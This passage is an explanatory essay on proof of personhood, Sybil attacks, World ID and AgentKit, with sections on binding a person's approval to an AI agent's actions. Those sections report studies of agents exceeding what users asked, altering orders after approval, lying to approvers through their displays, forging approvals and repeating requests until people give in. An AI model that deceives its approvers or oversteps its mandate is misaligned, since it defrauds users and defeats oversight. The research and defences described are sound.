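To enforce the limit, the seller needs to know that each buyer is *distinct*, meaning that no two buyers in the sale are the same person. Knowing that a buyer is *human* doesn't help much. Websites have long tested for this with picture puzzles, which AI systems can now solve, and even if only people could solve them, one person could solve fifty. A *name* doesn't show that a buyer is distinct either, because one person may have accounts under a maiden name and a married name, and two fans may both be called Maria Garcia. The seller doesn't need names anyway, since a nullifier can reveal repeat purchases without them.

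*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) similarly separates identity from personhood. Identity distinguishes people by their attributes and affiliations, while personhood gives every real person the same right to take part, regardless of identity. The paper is about voting, but a limit of four tickets per person is the same kind of rule as one vote per person, and both fail if one person can take part twice.

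### Douceur's argument

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined when a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are different parties. The question mattered for shared file storage. A user who keeps copies of a file on five strangers' machines is safe if one stranger is dishonest, but not if one stranger runs all five. With the ticket seller in place of the computer, the premises are roughly these:

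1. The seller meets strangers only through messages. All it can recognise again is an *identity*, such as a public key, and anyone can make as many keys as they like.
2. The seller can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from strangers it has already accepted.
3. There is no trusted authority.
4. The seller's own tests can only measure resources, because two parties can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone.
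5. Some parties have far more resources than others, and nobody can make everyone take the test at the same moment.
6. Some of the strangers who vouch for others are dishonest, and a larger system has more of them.

Suppose the seller sends every buyer a computational puzzle and sells only to those who solve it within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone to solve in that time. A broker whose servers are 10,000 times as fast as that phone can solve 10,000 puzzles in the minute and pass as 10,000 buyers. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If the seller tests buyers one after another, the broker can reuse the same servers for each test and present any number of identities.

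Vouching does not solve the problem. If the seller accepts a new buyer once q accepted buyers vouch for it, a broker who gets q false buyers accepted can have them vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with a single old phone can obtain multiple identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker divides the honest participants into groups of q, presents a different identity to each group in turn, and passes every test with the same phone. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker ends up with 200 identities, each vouched for by five honest participants.

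Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can resist the attack only if everyone has nearly identical resources, everyone validates all identities simultaneously, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the system. He considers these conditions unjustifiable as assumptions about a large system and unachievable in practice.

Some systems that appear to work without an authority depend on one that nobody mentions. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses, and so relies on the organisation that allocates addresses. A change to the allocation rules could break the network's security even if its code stayed the same. Ticket sellers who use phone numbers to count buyers similarly rely on phone companies, which never promised to give each person only one number.

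The argument shows that an authority is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to ensure this.

Each later scheme has to drop one of the premises. Credentials based on passports or tax numbers rely on an authority. So does World ID, which scans people's irises, because somebody must control the scanners and the record of who has already enrolled. Pseudonym parties, one of the approaches in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, drop the premise about unequal resources and separate tests. Everyone comes to a meeting at the same time and leaves with one token, and nobody can attend as two people. The cryptocurrency network Idena tries to do the same online by having its members solve puzzles at the same hour.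 Social vouching schemes depend on a newcomer needing more vouchers than an attacker can gather.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, accept the need for an authority but try to prevent it from learning what people do. Their proposal has two core requirements. Under the *credential limit*, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The issuer must check at enrolment whether the person already has one, and use expiry dates or regular re-authentication to reduce the harm from theft and transfer. Under *unlinkable pseudonymity*, the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Neither the issuer nor the services can link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

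For example, a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. The fan submits the number, and the issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with it. The fan's phone then creates a long random secret, which the issuer signs without seeing it (a blind signature). The issuer's records show that this tax number has a credential, but not which secret goes with it. The nullifier that the phone computes from this secret for Seller A's sale is the fan's pseudonym there. A service can allow more than one account per person by counting how often each credential is used.

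Lost phones make the limit harder to enforce. Suppose the fan buys four tickets, reports the phone lost and receives a new credential with a new secret. The nullifier is now different, so Seller A would sell the fan four more. Adler and colleagues recognise that recovery must be hard enough to preserve the limit without cutting off someone who misplaces a phone from important services. An issuer could make a replacement credential valid only from the following month, which would protect most ticket sales but lock honest people out for weeks.

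Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can exclude someone from online life. The limit therefore applies per issuer. If Seller A accepts credentials from five issuers that do not compare their records, a fan who enrols with all five can buy 20 tickets. The seller can prevent this by accepting only one issuer, but this gives that issuer the power Adler and colleagues hoped to spread among several. They prefer to allow each person a small, limited number of credentials, which seems reasonable for social media but less so for a sold-out concert.

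The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, as was the case in 2024. Neither limit is guaranteed to last, and the second must be checked separately for each cryptographic scheme. Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive also co-founded the company that developed World ID. The paper discloses this connection and does not endorse any particular system.

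Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could use the credential to vouch for an AI agent without giving a name. If the agent caused harm and the person did nothing about it, the service could suspend the credential, which would also stop the person from vouching for other agents. Anyone seeking compensation would still not know whom to sue. Adler and colleagues expect the scheme to work even if it is voluntary, because services will become suspicious of agents that nobody has vouched for. But services would then also be suspicious of agents whose users cannot get a credential.

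### A cryptographic definition

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to define these ideas precisely. It defines a proof of personhood as convincing, privacy-preserving evidence that a participant is a real, unique and reputable human, optionally with verified attributes such as age. The reputation requirement goes beyond Adler and colleagues' definition and calls for a second kind of credential. A trusted authority issues a personhood credential, which attests to uniqueness and basic attributes. People also issue *relationship credentials* to one another, which record reputation and real-world dealings.

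The framework defines security through *ideal functionalities*, each an imaginary, perfectly honest assistant that does the required job and reveals nothing else. For the concert, it might be a clerk who knows every fan by sight and tells the seller only "this person has already bought two." A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the clerk. Choudhuri and colleagues write such definitions for Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts, then combine the two kinds of credential with zero-knowledge proofs to build efficient protocols that meet them.

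A proof of this kind depends on correct enrolment. If the authority gives somebody two personhood credentials, the cryptography will treat that person as two people. Relationship credentials also need an authority, since they add reputation to people whom an authority has already counted. The design therefore avoids the problem in Douceur's result about vouching, where attackers create new identities by vouching for one another.

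### Enrolment by document, biometrics or vouching

Which of the three ways of enrolling people is best depends on what goes wrong with each.

| | Government document | Biometrics | Social vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | A person with two nationalities may enrol twice, and forged documents may pass | A scan may wrongly match a stranger's, or fail to match the same person's earlier scan | A small group can vouch for people who do not exist |
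| Exclusion | People without papers, including many refugees | People who live far from a scanner or whom it cannot read | Newcomers and people with few contacts |
| Coercion | A government can refuse credentials to its opponents | Somebody can force or pay a person to be scanned, and nobody can replace an iris | Friends, relatives or employers can apply pressure |
| What the issuer must remember | Which documents it has already accepted | Something it can compare with every new scan | Who vouched for whom, unless cryptography hides it |

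Relying on identity documents excludes many people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Checking documents remotely is also becoming less reliable, because AI tools can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy genuine photographs of people with their passports. A passport's chip is harder to fake than a photograph of the passport, but it shows only that somebody has the passport.

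Vouching needs no documents or special equipment, and it may suit a village or an association whose members know each other. It suits a ticket seller least, because the seller knows none of the people involved and a broker's employees would vouch for one another. Biometrics come closest to measuring what the seller cares about, since a person has only one pair of irises, but they require the issuer to keep the most sensitive records.

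### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, was the largest of the proof-of-personhood systems whose size Adler and colleagues reported in 2024. To get its full "proof of human", a person visits an Orb, a device that photographs the eyes and face. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company as saying that the Orb turns the images into an *iris code*, checks that the person has never enrolled before, encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone.

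The duplicate check becomes harder as the system grows, because the Orb has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, and N people have enrolled, the chance that an honest newcomer wrongly matches somebody is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

or about N × f when that is small (treating the comparisons as independent). With 17.9 million people and a false match rate of one in a billion, the system would turn away about one honest newcomer in 56. To turn away fewer than one in a thousand, it would need a rate below about one in 18 billion. The operator can demand a closer match before it calls two scans the same, but then more people will succeed in enrolling twice.

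The check also requires the system as a whole to store data that allows an approximate comparison, because two scans of the same eye differ slightly. The marketing blog Digital Applied reports that World deletes the iris code and keeps only a cryptographic commitment derived from it. If that commitment works like an ordinary hash, it would not be enough for the Orb to recognise a returning person, because the two scans would produce different hashes. The system can split the comparison data among several organisations so that none of them can read an iris code alone. This protects against a single thief or dishonest employee, but not against all the organisations acting together.

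When a service asks for proof, the phone gives a zero-knowledge proof that its owner is in World's registry, without revealing which entry is theirs. A common way to do this is to store the entries in a tree of hashes. Each person's entry is a leaf, and each higher node is a hash of the two below it, so the hash at the top depends on every leaf. In a tree with room for 33 million people, the path from a leaf to the top takes 25 steps. The phone proves that it knows such a path and the secret behind the leaf, and the service sees only the hash at the top.

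The phone also sends a nullifier for the action. The documentation for World ID's code, docs.rs' *world id primitives*, distinguishes this from a "session nullifier", which does not guarantee that a World ID is unique. A seller who stored the session nullifier instead would not detect repeat customers.

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), up from the 6 million that Worldcoin announced in July 2024. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, so a concert in Chicago that sold only to World ID holders would exclude well over 99% of the continent. World's "Concert Kit", also announced in April 2026, lets artists reserve tickets for verified humans, which avoids that problem if they reserve only part of the venue. Singal's *World brings biometric proof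 of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that in October the company launched tools for banks that include agent verification.

Not every World ID check establishes that a person is distinct. A service can ask for a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and Axios reports that each company chooses which to require. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that proof of human still requires an Orb. A seller that accepts selfies to avoid turning fans away would again be checking only whether a buyer is human, and the check would not be very reliable.

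Regulators have objected mainly to how World enrols people. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* lists suspensions or investigations in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea. In 2025 the High Court of Kenya ruled that Worldcoin's collection of biometric data there in 2023 had been illegal, and Spain ordered the deletion of all iris data collected in the country. Some other restrictions on the project have since ended. World replies that its zero-knowledge design lets people prove they are unique without sharing personal information. That is a good answer to the worry that a ticket seller will learn who the fan is, but it doesn't address a court's objection to how the company obtained the scans. World built its network partly by offering cryptocurrency for them, as Snow (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman's human verification company is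 now building for AI agents*, and payment makes it harder to tell whether poor people consented freely.

### Renting a person

A valid proof shows that an issuer once gave a credential to a person, but not that this person is the one using it. If the seller allows N tickets per credential, a broker who rents k credentials can buy kN tickets even though the cryptography and the duplicate check both work correctly.

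There is good evidence that people will give others control of their verified accounts for money. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Real people took Idena's regular tests, but many had handed their secret keys to "puppeteers", who controlled the accounts and at best paid them for proving their uniqueness again every few weeks. Payments as low as $2 to $14 were enough. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and received almost half the rewards.

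Account lending is a serious problem for Adler and colleagues' requirement of regular re-authentication. They foresaw "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI systems. Re-authentication stops a thief because the real owner will not cooperate, but a willing lender takes the test again for another payment.

Idena's prices can give a rough cost for evading the ticket limit. Suppose a broker rents each credential once, for r dollars. The rent comes to r/N per ticket, and the scheme pays if the broker makes more than that on each resale, ignoring other costs. For the numbers of tickets in two of the suits against brokers, and the seller's limit of four:

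| Concert | Tickets | Credentials needed | Rent at $2 each | Rent at $14 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallica | 277 | 70 | $140 | $980 |
| Beyoncé | 7,624 | 1,906 | $3,812 | $26,684 |

The broker in the Beyoncé case allegedly made $833,000, or about $109 a ticket. At that rate, renting credentials would remain worthwhile until each one cost about $437. If the seller cut the limit to one ticket, the broker would need 7,624 credentials, which at $14 each would still cost only 13% of the $833,000. That limit would also prevent families from buying seats together.

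The actual price might be higher. Idena was a small network with several thousand members, and someone who can enrol only once in a lifetime may be reluctant to risk a suspension. But when a nullifier is tied to one concert, people who don't want to go lose little by lending their credentials, because they give up only the right to buy tickets they would not have bought. The 1,906 credentials for the Beyoncé concert would come from less than 0.2% of World's users in North America.

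A personhood credential does make the broker's job harder. Virtual card numbers are nearly unlimited, but with a credential the broker has to find 1,906 real people, who would all be witnesses. This raises the price of each extra identity, so the credential's usefulness to a seller depends on whether the new price exceeds the value of what is being sold. The price is probably high enough to protect a free trial worth $3, but probably not a stadium concert.

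### AgentKit

World launched AgentKit in March 2026 so that people could lend their proof of personhood to their agents. The owner first gets a World ID at an Orb. The agent has a *wallet*, which here is a signing key with a public address. The owner approves that address in World's app. A public registry called AgentBook then records the address with a nullifier for the owner. The agent never receives the World ID.

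When the agent makes a request, it signs a short-lived message that includes the web address it wants to use. As Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains, the service checks the signature and looks up the agent in AgentBook. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, then provides a browser that bot-detection companies recognise. A paying agent without a valid proof still gets an ordinary browser, so people without a World ID can use the service.

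The search company Exa uses AgentKit to limit free use. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, each person gets 100 free requests a month, however many agents they have. If a fan's first agent makes 70 requests, a second agent has 30 left. Searches and page retrievals have separate allowances. The ticket seller could apply its limit of four in the same way.

World demonstrated this with 500 hats, limited to one per verified human. People in several countries claimed all of them, and Unchained reports that creating extra agents did not make anyone eligible for extra hats. A developer in Kyoto describes the process in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0* (bykamo). The shop gave the agent a discount code whose last characters matched those of the nullifier from the AgentBook registration, which suggests that the shop derived the code from the nullifier. The sale was a good test of whether the system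 could limit each person to one hat, but it could not have detected people renting World IDs, because a claim through a borrowed ID would have looked the same.

The matching characters also point to a privacy problem. In these descriptions, AgentBook stores the same code for an owner across all services, and any service that looks up the agent can see it. Seller A and Seller B could then link the fan's purchases by comparing codes, even if the fan used a different agent at each. Neither would learn the fan's name, but this would violate Adler and colleagues' requirement that pseudonyms be unlinkable. World ID can produce a different nullifier for each service, so the problem comes from the shared registry rather than the underlying credential.

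In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that payment alone cannot make ticket sales fair, because agents with enough money can buy everything. Requiring proof of personhood as well, the engineer says, stops swarms of agents from hoarding tickets. This works against a swarm that belongs to one person with one credential, but a broker with rented credentials can pay for the tickets and pass the personhood check. The engineer also expects later versions to accept passports with readable chips, which would help people who live far from an Orb iris scanner. But if the system did not recognise that an iris and a passport belonged to the same person, it would count that person twice.

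### Delegating or renting?

Suppose a fan registers an agent that runs on an operator's servers. On the same day, a student with no interest in the concert registers a broker's agent in exchange for $14. Both have genuine World IDs, both approve the registration in the app, and AgentBook records the same kind of entry for each. Seller A cannot use the proofs to distinguish the two purchases, because a real person authorised each agent.

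The seller could look for other signs of a broker. A single company that runs agents for 2,000 people might be a broker or the provider of a popular assistant. Tickets all sent to one email address or bought on one card are better evidence, although brokers already know how to vary both. Collecting these details also removes much of the anonymity the credential was supposed to provide. Even with complete information, some cases would remain unclear. A daughter who buys tickets with her mother's credential may be helping her mother, borrowing the credential for herself, or both.

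Ohlhaver and colleagues similarly found that Idena could filter out bots but could not separate the problem of people acting like bots from the wider problem of collusion. AgentKit may even make renting easier, because Idena's members had to give puppeteers their secret keys, whereas an AgentKit user can approve a broker's agent and keep control of the World ID. The features that make delegation safe for an honest fan also make lending safe for the student, who will presumably accept a lower price.

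The seller can ask for live approval of each purchase, but the student can give that too, for a slightly larger fee. Asking for the person again at the door is more effective. If each group of up to four can enter only with someone who holds the credential that bought the tickets, the broker needs a lender at the stadium for every four seats, or at least the lender's unlocked phone. However, a fan who fell ill could not simply give the tickets to friends. The method also works only for things that people collect in person, so Exa could not use it to check who reads its search results.

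## Proving that a person approved a particular action

A personhood credential shows that an issuer checked, perhaps months ago, that the fan is a real person. It doesn't show that the fan knows about the order the agent is placing tonight. If that order exceeds the agent's mandate, say because the ticket costs $450, the seller or the fan's bank may want evidence that the fan agreed to it.

Enrolment, presence, understanding and agreement are separate facts, and a system can have evidence of one without the next. An agent can present the fan's credential while the fan is asleep. The fan can touch the phone's fingerprint sensor to dismiss a prompt without reading it. Or the fan can read the prompt, understand that the tickets cost $450 and put the phone down without answering, after which badly designed software treats a minute without a response as approval.

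The approval system that the company Tempo built for high-impact operations requires a physical action by an authorised person and an approval that covers one specific operation. Devices can test for both, but not for whether the person understood what they were approving, although a good display makes that more likely.

### Passkeys and their flags

When the fan registers a passkey with Seller A, the phone creates a key pair for that site alone and sends Seller A the public key. At each later login, Seller A sends a *challenge*, normally a fresh random number. The browser adds the site's address, the fan responds to a prompt, and the phone signs a hash of the challenge and address together with some data of its own. That data includes a counter and two flags:

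- *User presence* means that somebody made a physical gesture, such as pressing a button.
- *User verification* means that the device also checked who it was, with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN.

Anyone who picks up a security key with a plain button can set the presence flag. The verification flag is stronger evidence, but a partner who knows the owner's PIN can set it too. Neither flag records what the person was reading at the time.

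### Signing the order

A passkey will sign any challenge, so the challenge can be a hash of the order. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that does this. It runs on a separate machine between the agent and the services the agent uses. Slightly simplified, it computes

h = H(order)

c = H(h, approval number, random number)

and sends c to the fan's phone as the challenge. The order here is "Seller A, 12 June, 2 tickets, $150 each", with an expiry time. Suppose that h begins with 4be1, and that after the fan approves, the agent changes the price to $450. The gateway hashes the new order and gets a completely different code, say d907, which leads to a different c. The fan's signature is still valid for the old challenge, but it doesn't match the new one, so the gateway refuses. The agent can't sign the new challenge without the phone's private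 key. Nor can it look for a $450 order that also hashes to 4be1, because the hash function is collision-resistant.

The gateway has to write every order in one fixed format, since "$150" and "150.00 USD" would give different hashes. It must also accept each approval only once, as with ChainIT's single-use credentials.

Many agent systems don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. In their simulations, attempts to change an action after approval always succeeded when the approval was unbound and never succeeded against their gateway.

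Ganesan's Agent Authenticator has a similar step for actions that need fresh approval under the mandate. It sends a summary of the action to the person's device, where a passkey signs a hash of the agent's whole message to the service. The message replaces the two passkey flags with one that means the agent is acting within its mandate and another that means a person approved this exact action. A routine purchase needs only the first flag.

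European rules for remote payments already include this idea, called *dynamic linking*. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. For tickets this isn't quite enough, because two seats on the wrong night can have the same price and seller as two on the right night. When Kodathala and colleagues showed a simulated approver only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when they showed it the full details.

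### Approval on a second device

If the agent controls the fan's laptop, an approval sent from that laptop may prove nothing. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any system in which all messages between the person and the service pass through a machine the agent controls. The proof assumes that the person and the service start without a shared secret. The agent then sees everything the fan sees, so it can work out what the fan would send to approve an order and send exactly that while the fan presses "no". Any system that accepts the fan's honest approval must also accept this forgery, so better cryptography on the laptop would not help.

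A separate trusted device can solve the problem if it meets two conditions. First, it must either show the person something the agent cannot read, such as a code on its screen, or take input the agent cannot fake, such as a button press. Second, the agent must be unable to impersonate the device to the service. The device therefore needs to prove that it generated its own key, usually with a statement signed under the manufacturer's authority. Otherwise, the agent could make a key, enrol it as "the fan's phone" and approve its own requests. Breckenridge and colleagues find that common authenticator apps and hardware wallets generally do not provide this proof.

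They also consider people who want the agent to approve things for them. The student who rents out a World ID would be one. If the student can copy the key out of the phone, the broker's agent can use it for every later approval. If the key cannot leave the phone, someone has to touch the phone for each approval, though not necessarily the student. Ganesan similarly recommends that approvers use passkeys that stay on one device, because a passkey that syncs might end up on the laptop that the agent controls.

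Tests have so far found no benefit from using a second device. Kodathala and colleagues compared their phone approval with a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine, and the results matched in 137 of 140 test cases. The other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of their experiments let the attacker take over the machine's display, which is the attack a second device is meant to guard against. The phone also produced a signature that a bank or court could check later, while the confirmation screen did not.

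### The display

The phone signs the challenge without displaying it, and the fan could not interpret a hash anyway. The fan instead reads a summary that other software wrote. If the agent wrote it, the screen can show "2 tickets, $150 each" while the phone signs the hash of an order at $450. Every check then passes because the signature covers the $450 order.

Binding ensures that the service carries out what the person signed. The display must also match the signed data, a separate requirement often called *what you see is what you sign*. For years, cryptocurrency wallets have often failed this requirement by showing users only fragments of what a signature will authorise. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes this "blind signing" as a major route for phishing and fraud.

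The usual remedy is to have trusted software build the summary from the same data it hashes. The agent should not control that software, and preferably the seller should not either, since the seller would gain from showing $150 and collecting $450. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the summary lists every recipient, makes hidden characters visible and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Two different actions must never produce the same summary.

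They tested the design on simulated approvers and language models, so the results are weak evidence of how people would perform. When the agent lied about its actions, 54% of attacks got past a simulated approver that compared the agent's description with the task. With the trusted summary, 3% did. Another simulated approver, which believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, let through 54% with or without the trusted summary. Fifteen language models caught 30% of attacks when given the agent's descriptions and 98% when given the trusted summaries. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

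### How often people approve harmful requests

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes with answering many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

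The drop is good evidence of fatigue, but about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Testers might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also defending a decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check did worse on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, missing 17% of them.

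In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of these seven. In a second group, a model handled the actions it judged safe, and people approved 46%.

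A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then saw about 11 prompts on average, fewer than the first group, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller might well want the lounge pass. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts alone make people careful.

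What the prompt says matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step hides the problem. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

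| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last improvement, from the log to the statement, could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half of the requests were bad. People who see one bad request among hundreds of good ones will probably do worse, as Anthropic's testers did.

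*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Based on interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust.

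### Fewer prompts, or better ones

Suppose a share *c* of harmful actions triggers a prompt, and the person refuses a share *a* of those. The prompts then stop *c* × *a* of the harmful actions. Asking about every action raises *c* to 1 but lowers *a*. At the 5% refusal rate that Anthropic measured late in a session, prompts for every action would stop 5% of the harmful ones. If rarer prompts covered only half of the harmful actions but kept the refusal rate at its early level of 17%, they would stop 8.5%, which is better but still poor.

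The standard reply is to ask for approval only when an action is expensive or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. The fan's agent could reserve a refundable $20 seat without asking but request approval for a nonrefundable $900 order. There is some evidence that people pay attention when decisions are fewer and larger. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it proposes, although many of the plan rejections may be about taste rather than safety.

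This arrangement depends on sorting actions correctly. Kodathala and colleagues modelled an approver who tires over a session. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when every action needed approval, and 31% when only amounts and new payees did. In the second case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The last step in the invoice example would also be hard to sort, because it looks harmless by itself. An agent can also keep asking until the person gives in, so a system should limit the number of requests and lock the agent out after repeated refusals.

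An automated check may well protect the fan better than a tired person would, but it cannot give the seller evidence that a person approved the order. It therefore cannot replace a person's approval where the seller or the law requires that evidence.

### What an approval record reveals

A useful approval record also reveals private information. Ganesan's log records which agent acted, under whose mandate, what it did, to what target and with what outcome. If the fan turns down tickets at $250 and $220 and then accepts $180, the log reveals much the same information as the price ceiling in a mandate. The approval times show when the fan was awake and holding the phone. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes a framework from Mastercard and Google called Verifiable Intent, whose records combine the buyer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting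 transaction. Such a record would settle most disputes about a purchase, but many people would want to keep it private if it concerned a medical appointment or a political meeting.

Storing only a hash of each order helps a little, provided the hash includes a secret random number so that nobody can guess the order. Even when the orders stay hidden, the signature can link the fan's purchases, as AgentBook's shared code does. Passkeys normally use a different key for each site, but if the fan approves every purchase through one gateway with one passkey, each seller that checks the signature sees the same public key.

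## Credentials that cannot be linked, and limits on their use

Suppose an issuer signs a credential stating that its holder is an adult and a distinct person. The credential doesn't name the fan, but it contains the public key of the fan's phone so that a thief can't use a copy. The fan's agent shows it to Seller A on Monday and Seller B on Tuesday, sending the same key and issuer's signature both times. If the sellers compare records, they can match the two purchases. With the issuer's help, they can also learn the fan's name, as they could with a serial number.

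Many credential formats let the holder hide attributes. The issuer hashes each attribute together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. To prove their age, the fan reveals that attribute and its random number and leaves the others hashed. Seller A doesn't learn the fan's address, but the signature and the list of hashes are the same at every showing. Hiding attributes therefore doesn't provide unlinkability, which requires hiding that two showings come from the same holder.

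An issuer could give the fan fifty single-use copies of the credential, each with a different key and signature. The sellers could no longer match purchases by themselves. But the issuer would have a list of all fifty signatures, and with any seller's help could match them to purchases. To prevent this, the issuer must produce signatures that it cannot later recognise.

### Blind signatures

David Chaum found a way to do this in the early 1980s, while working on electronic cash. In his *blind signature*, the issuer signs a message without seeing it. His version uses RSA, one of the oldest signature systems. Small numbers are enough to show how it works.

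The issuer multiplies two primes, 61 and 53, to get n = 3233. It publishes n and a public exponent, e = 17, and keeps a private exponent, d = 2753. All results are remainders after division by n, written "mod n". The two exponents undo each other, so that

(aᵉ)ᵈ = a (mod n)

because 17 × 2753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 60 × 52 = 3120. To sign a message m, the issuer computes s = mᵈ. Anyone can check the signature by computing sᵉ and comparing it with m.

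The fan's phone wants a signature on m = 2790 without revealing that number:

1. The phone picks a random number r, say 7, and computes m × rᵉ = 2790 × 7¹⁷ = 1258 (mod 3233). It sends 1258 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs what it received: 1258²⁷⁵³ = 455 (mod 3233).
3. The phone divides by r and gets s = 455 / 7 = 65.

The division works because (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r, so dividing by r leaves an ordinary signature on m. Seller A can confirm that 65¹⁷ = 2790 (mod 3233). The issuer has seen only 1258 and 455, and the seller sees only 2790 and 65.

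Suppose the issuer tries to work out which customer received this signature. Another customer has shown the message 855 with the valid signature 123. If the fan had picked r = 2895, the blinded request for 855 would also have been 1258, and the issuer would also have replied 455. For any signed message and any request, there is a value of r that matches them, and each phone generated r at random. The issuer's records therefore fit all customers equally well, and more computing power would not help.

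In practice, n is at least 2048 bits long, and the phone gets a signature on a hash of the message. Without the hash, anyone could choose 65 as the signature, raise it to the 17th power and present the result, 2790, as a signed message.

Since the issuer can't see what it signs, it needs a separate key for each kind of permission. A signature from one key might mean "this person may make a free search", and a signature from another "this person may buy a ticket for 12 June". An issuer could track one fan by signing that fan's credentials with a separate key, which would make them recognisable everywhere. Phones need some way to check that everyone is getting the same public key, such as a public list.

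### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, an internet standard, turns blind signatures into single-use tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) examines how websites could use it to limit requests from AI agents. An *attester* checks that a user is within their allowance, an *issuer* signs the tokens, and an *origin*, the relying party, accepts them. Cloudflare suggests that the operator of an AI platform act as attester, since users already log in there. The process has four steps:

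1. The fan logs in, and the operator checks that the fan has not used up an allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. The fan's software picks a random 32-byte string k, blinds it and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer returns a blind signature, which the software unblinds to get a signature σ on k.
4. The agent sends k and σ to the origin, which accepts them if the signature is valid and k has never appeared before.

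Cloudflare calls k a nullifier, but k is random, whereas the nullifiers in earlier sections are computed from a secret the fan holds. It prevents the fan from using the same token twice, but only the attester limits how many tokens the fan gets. An operator has some reason to be strict, because the issuer can stop trusting an operator that allows too many tokens. But operators count accounts, so a ticket seller would need an attester that counts people, such as the issuer of a personhood credential.

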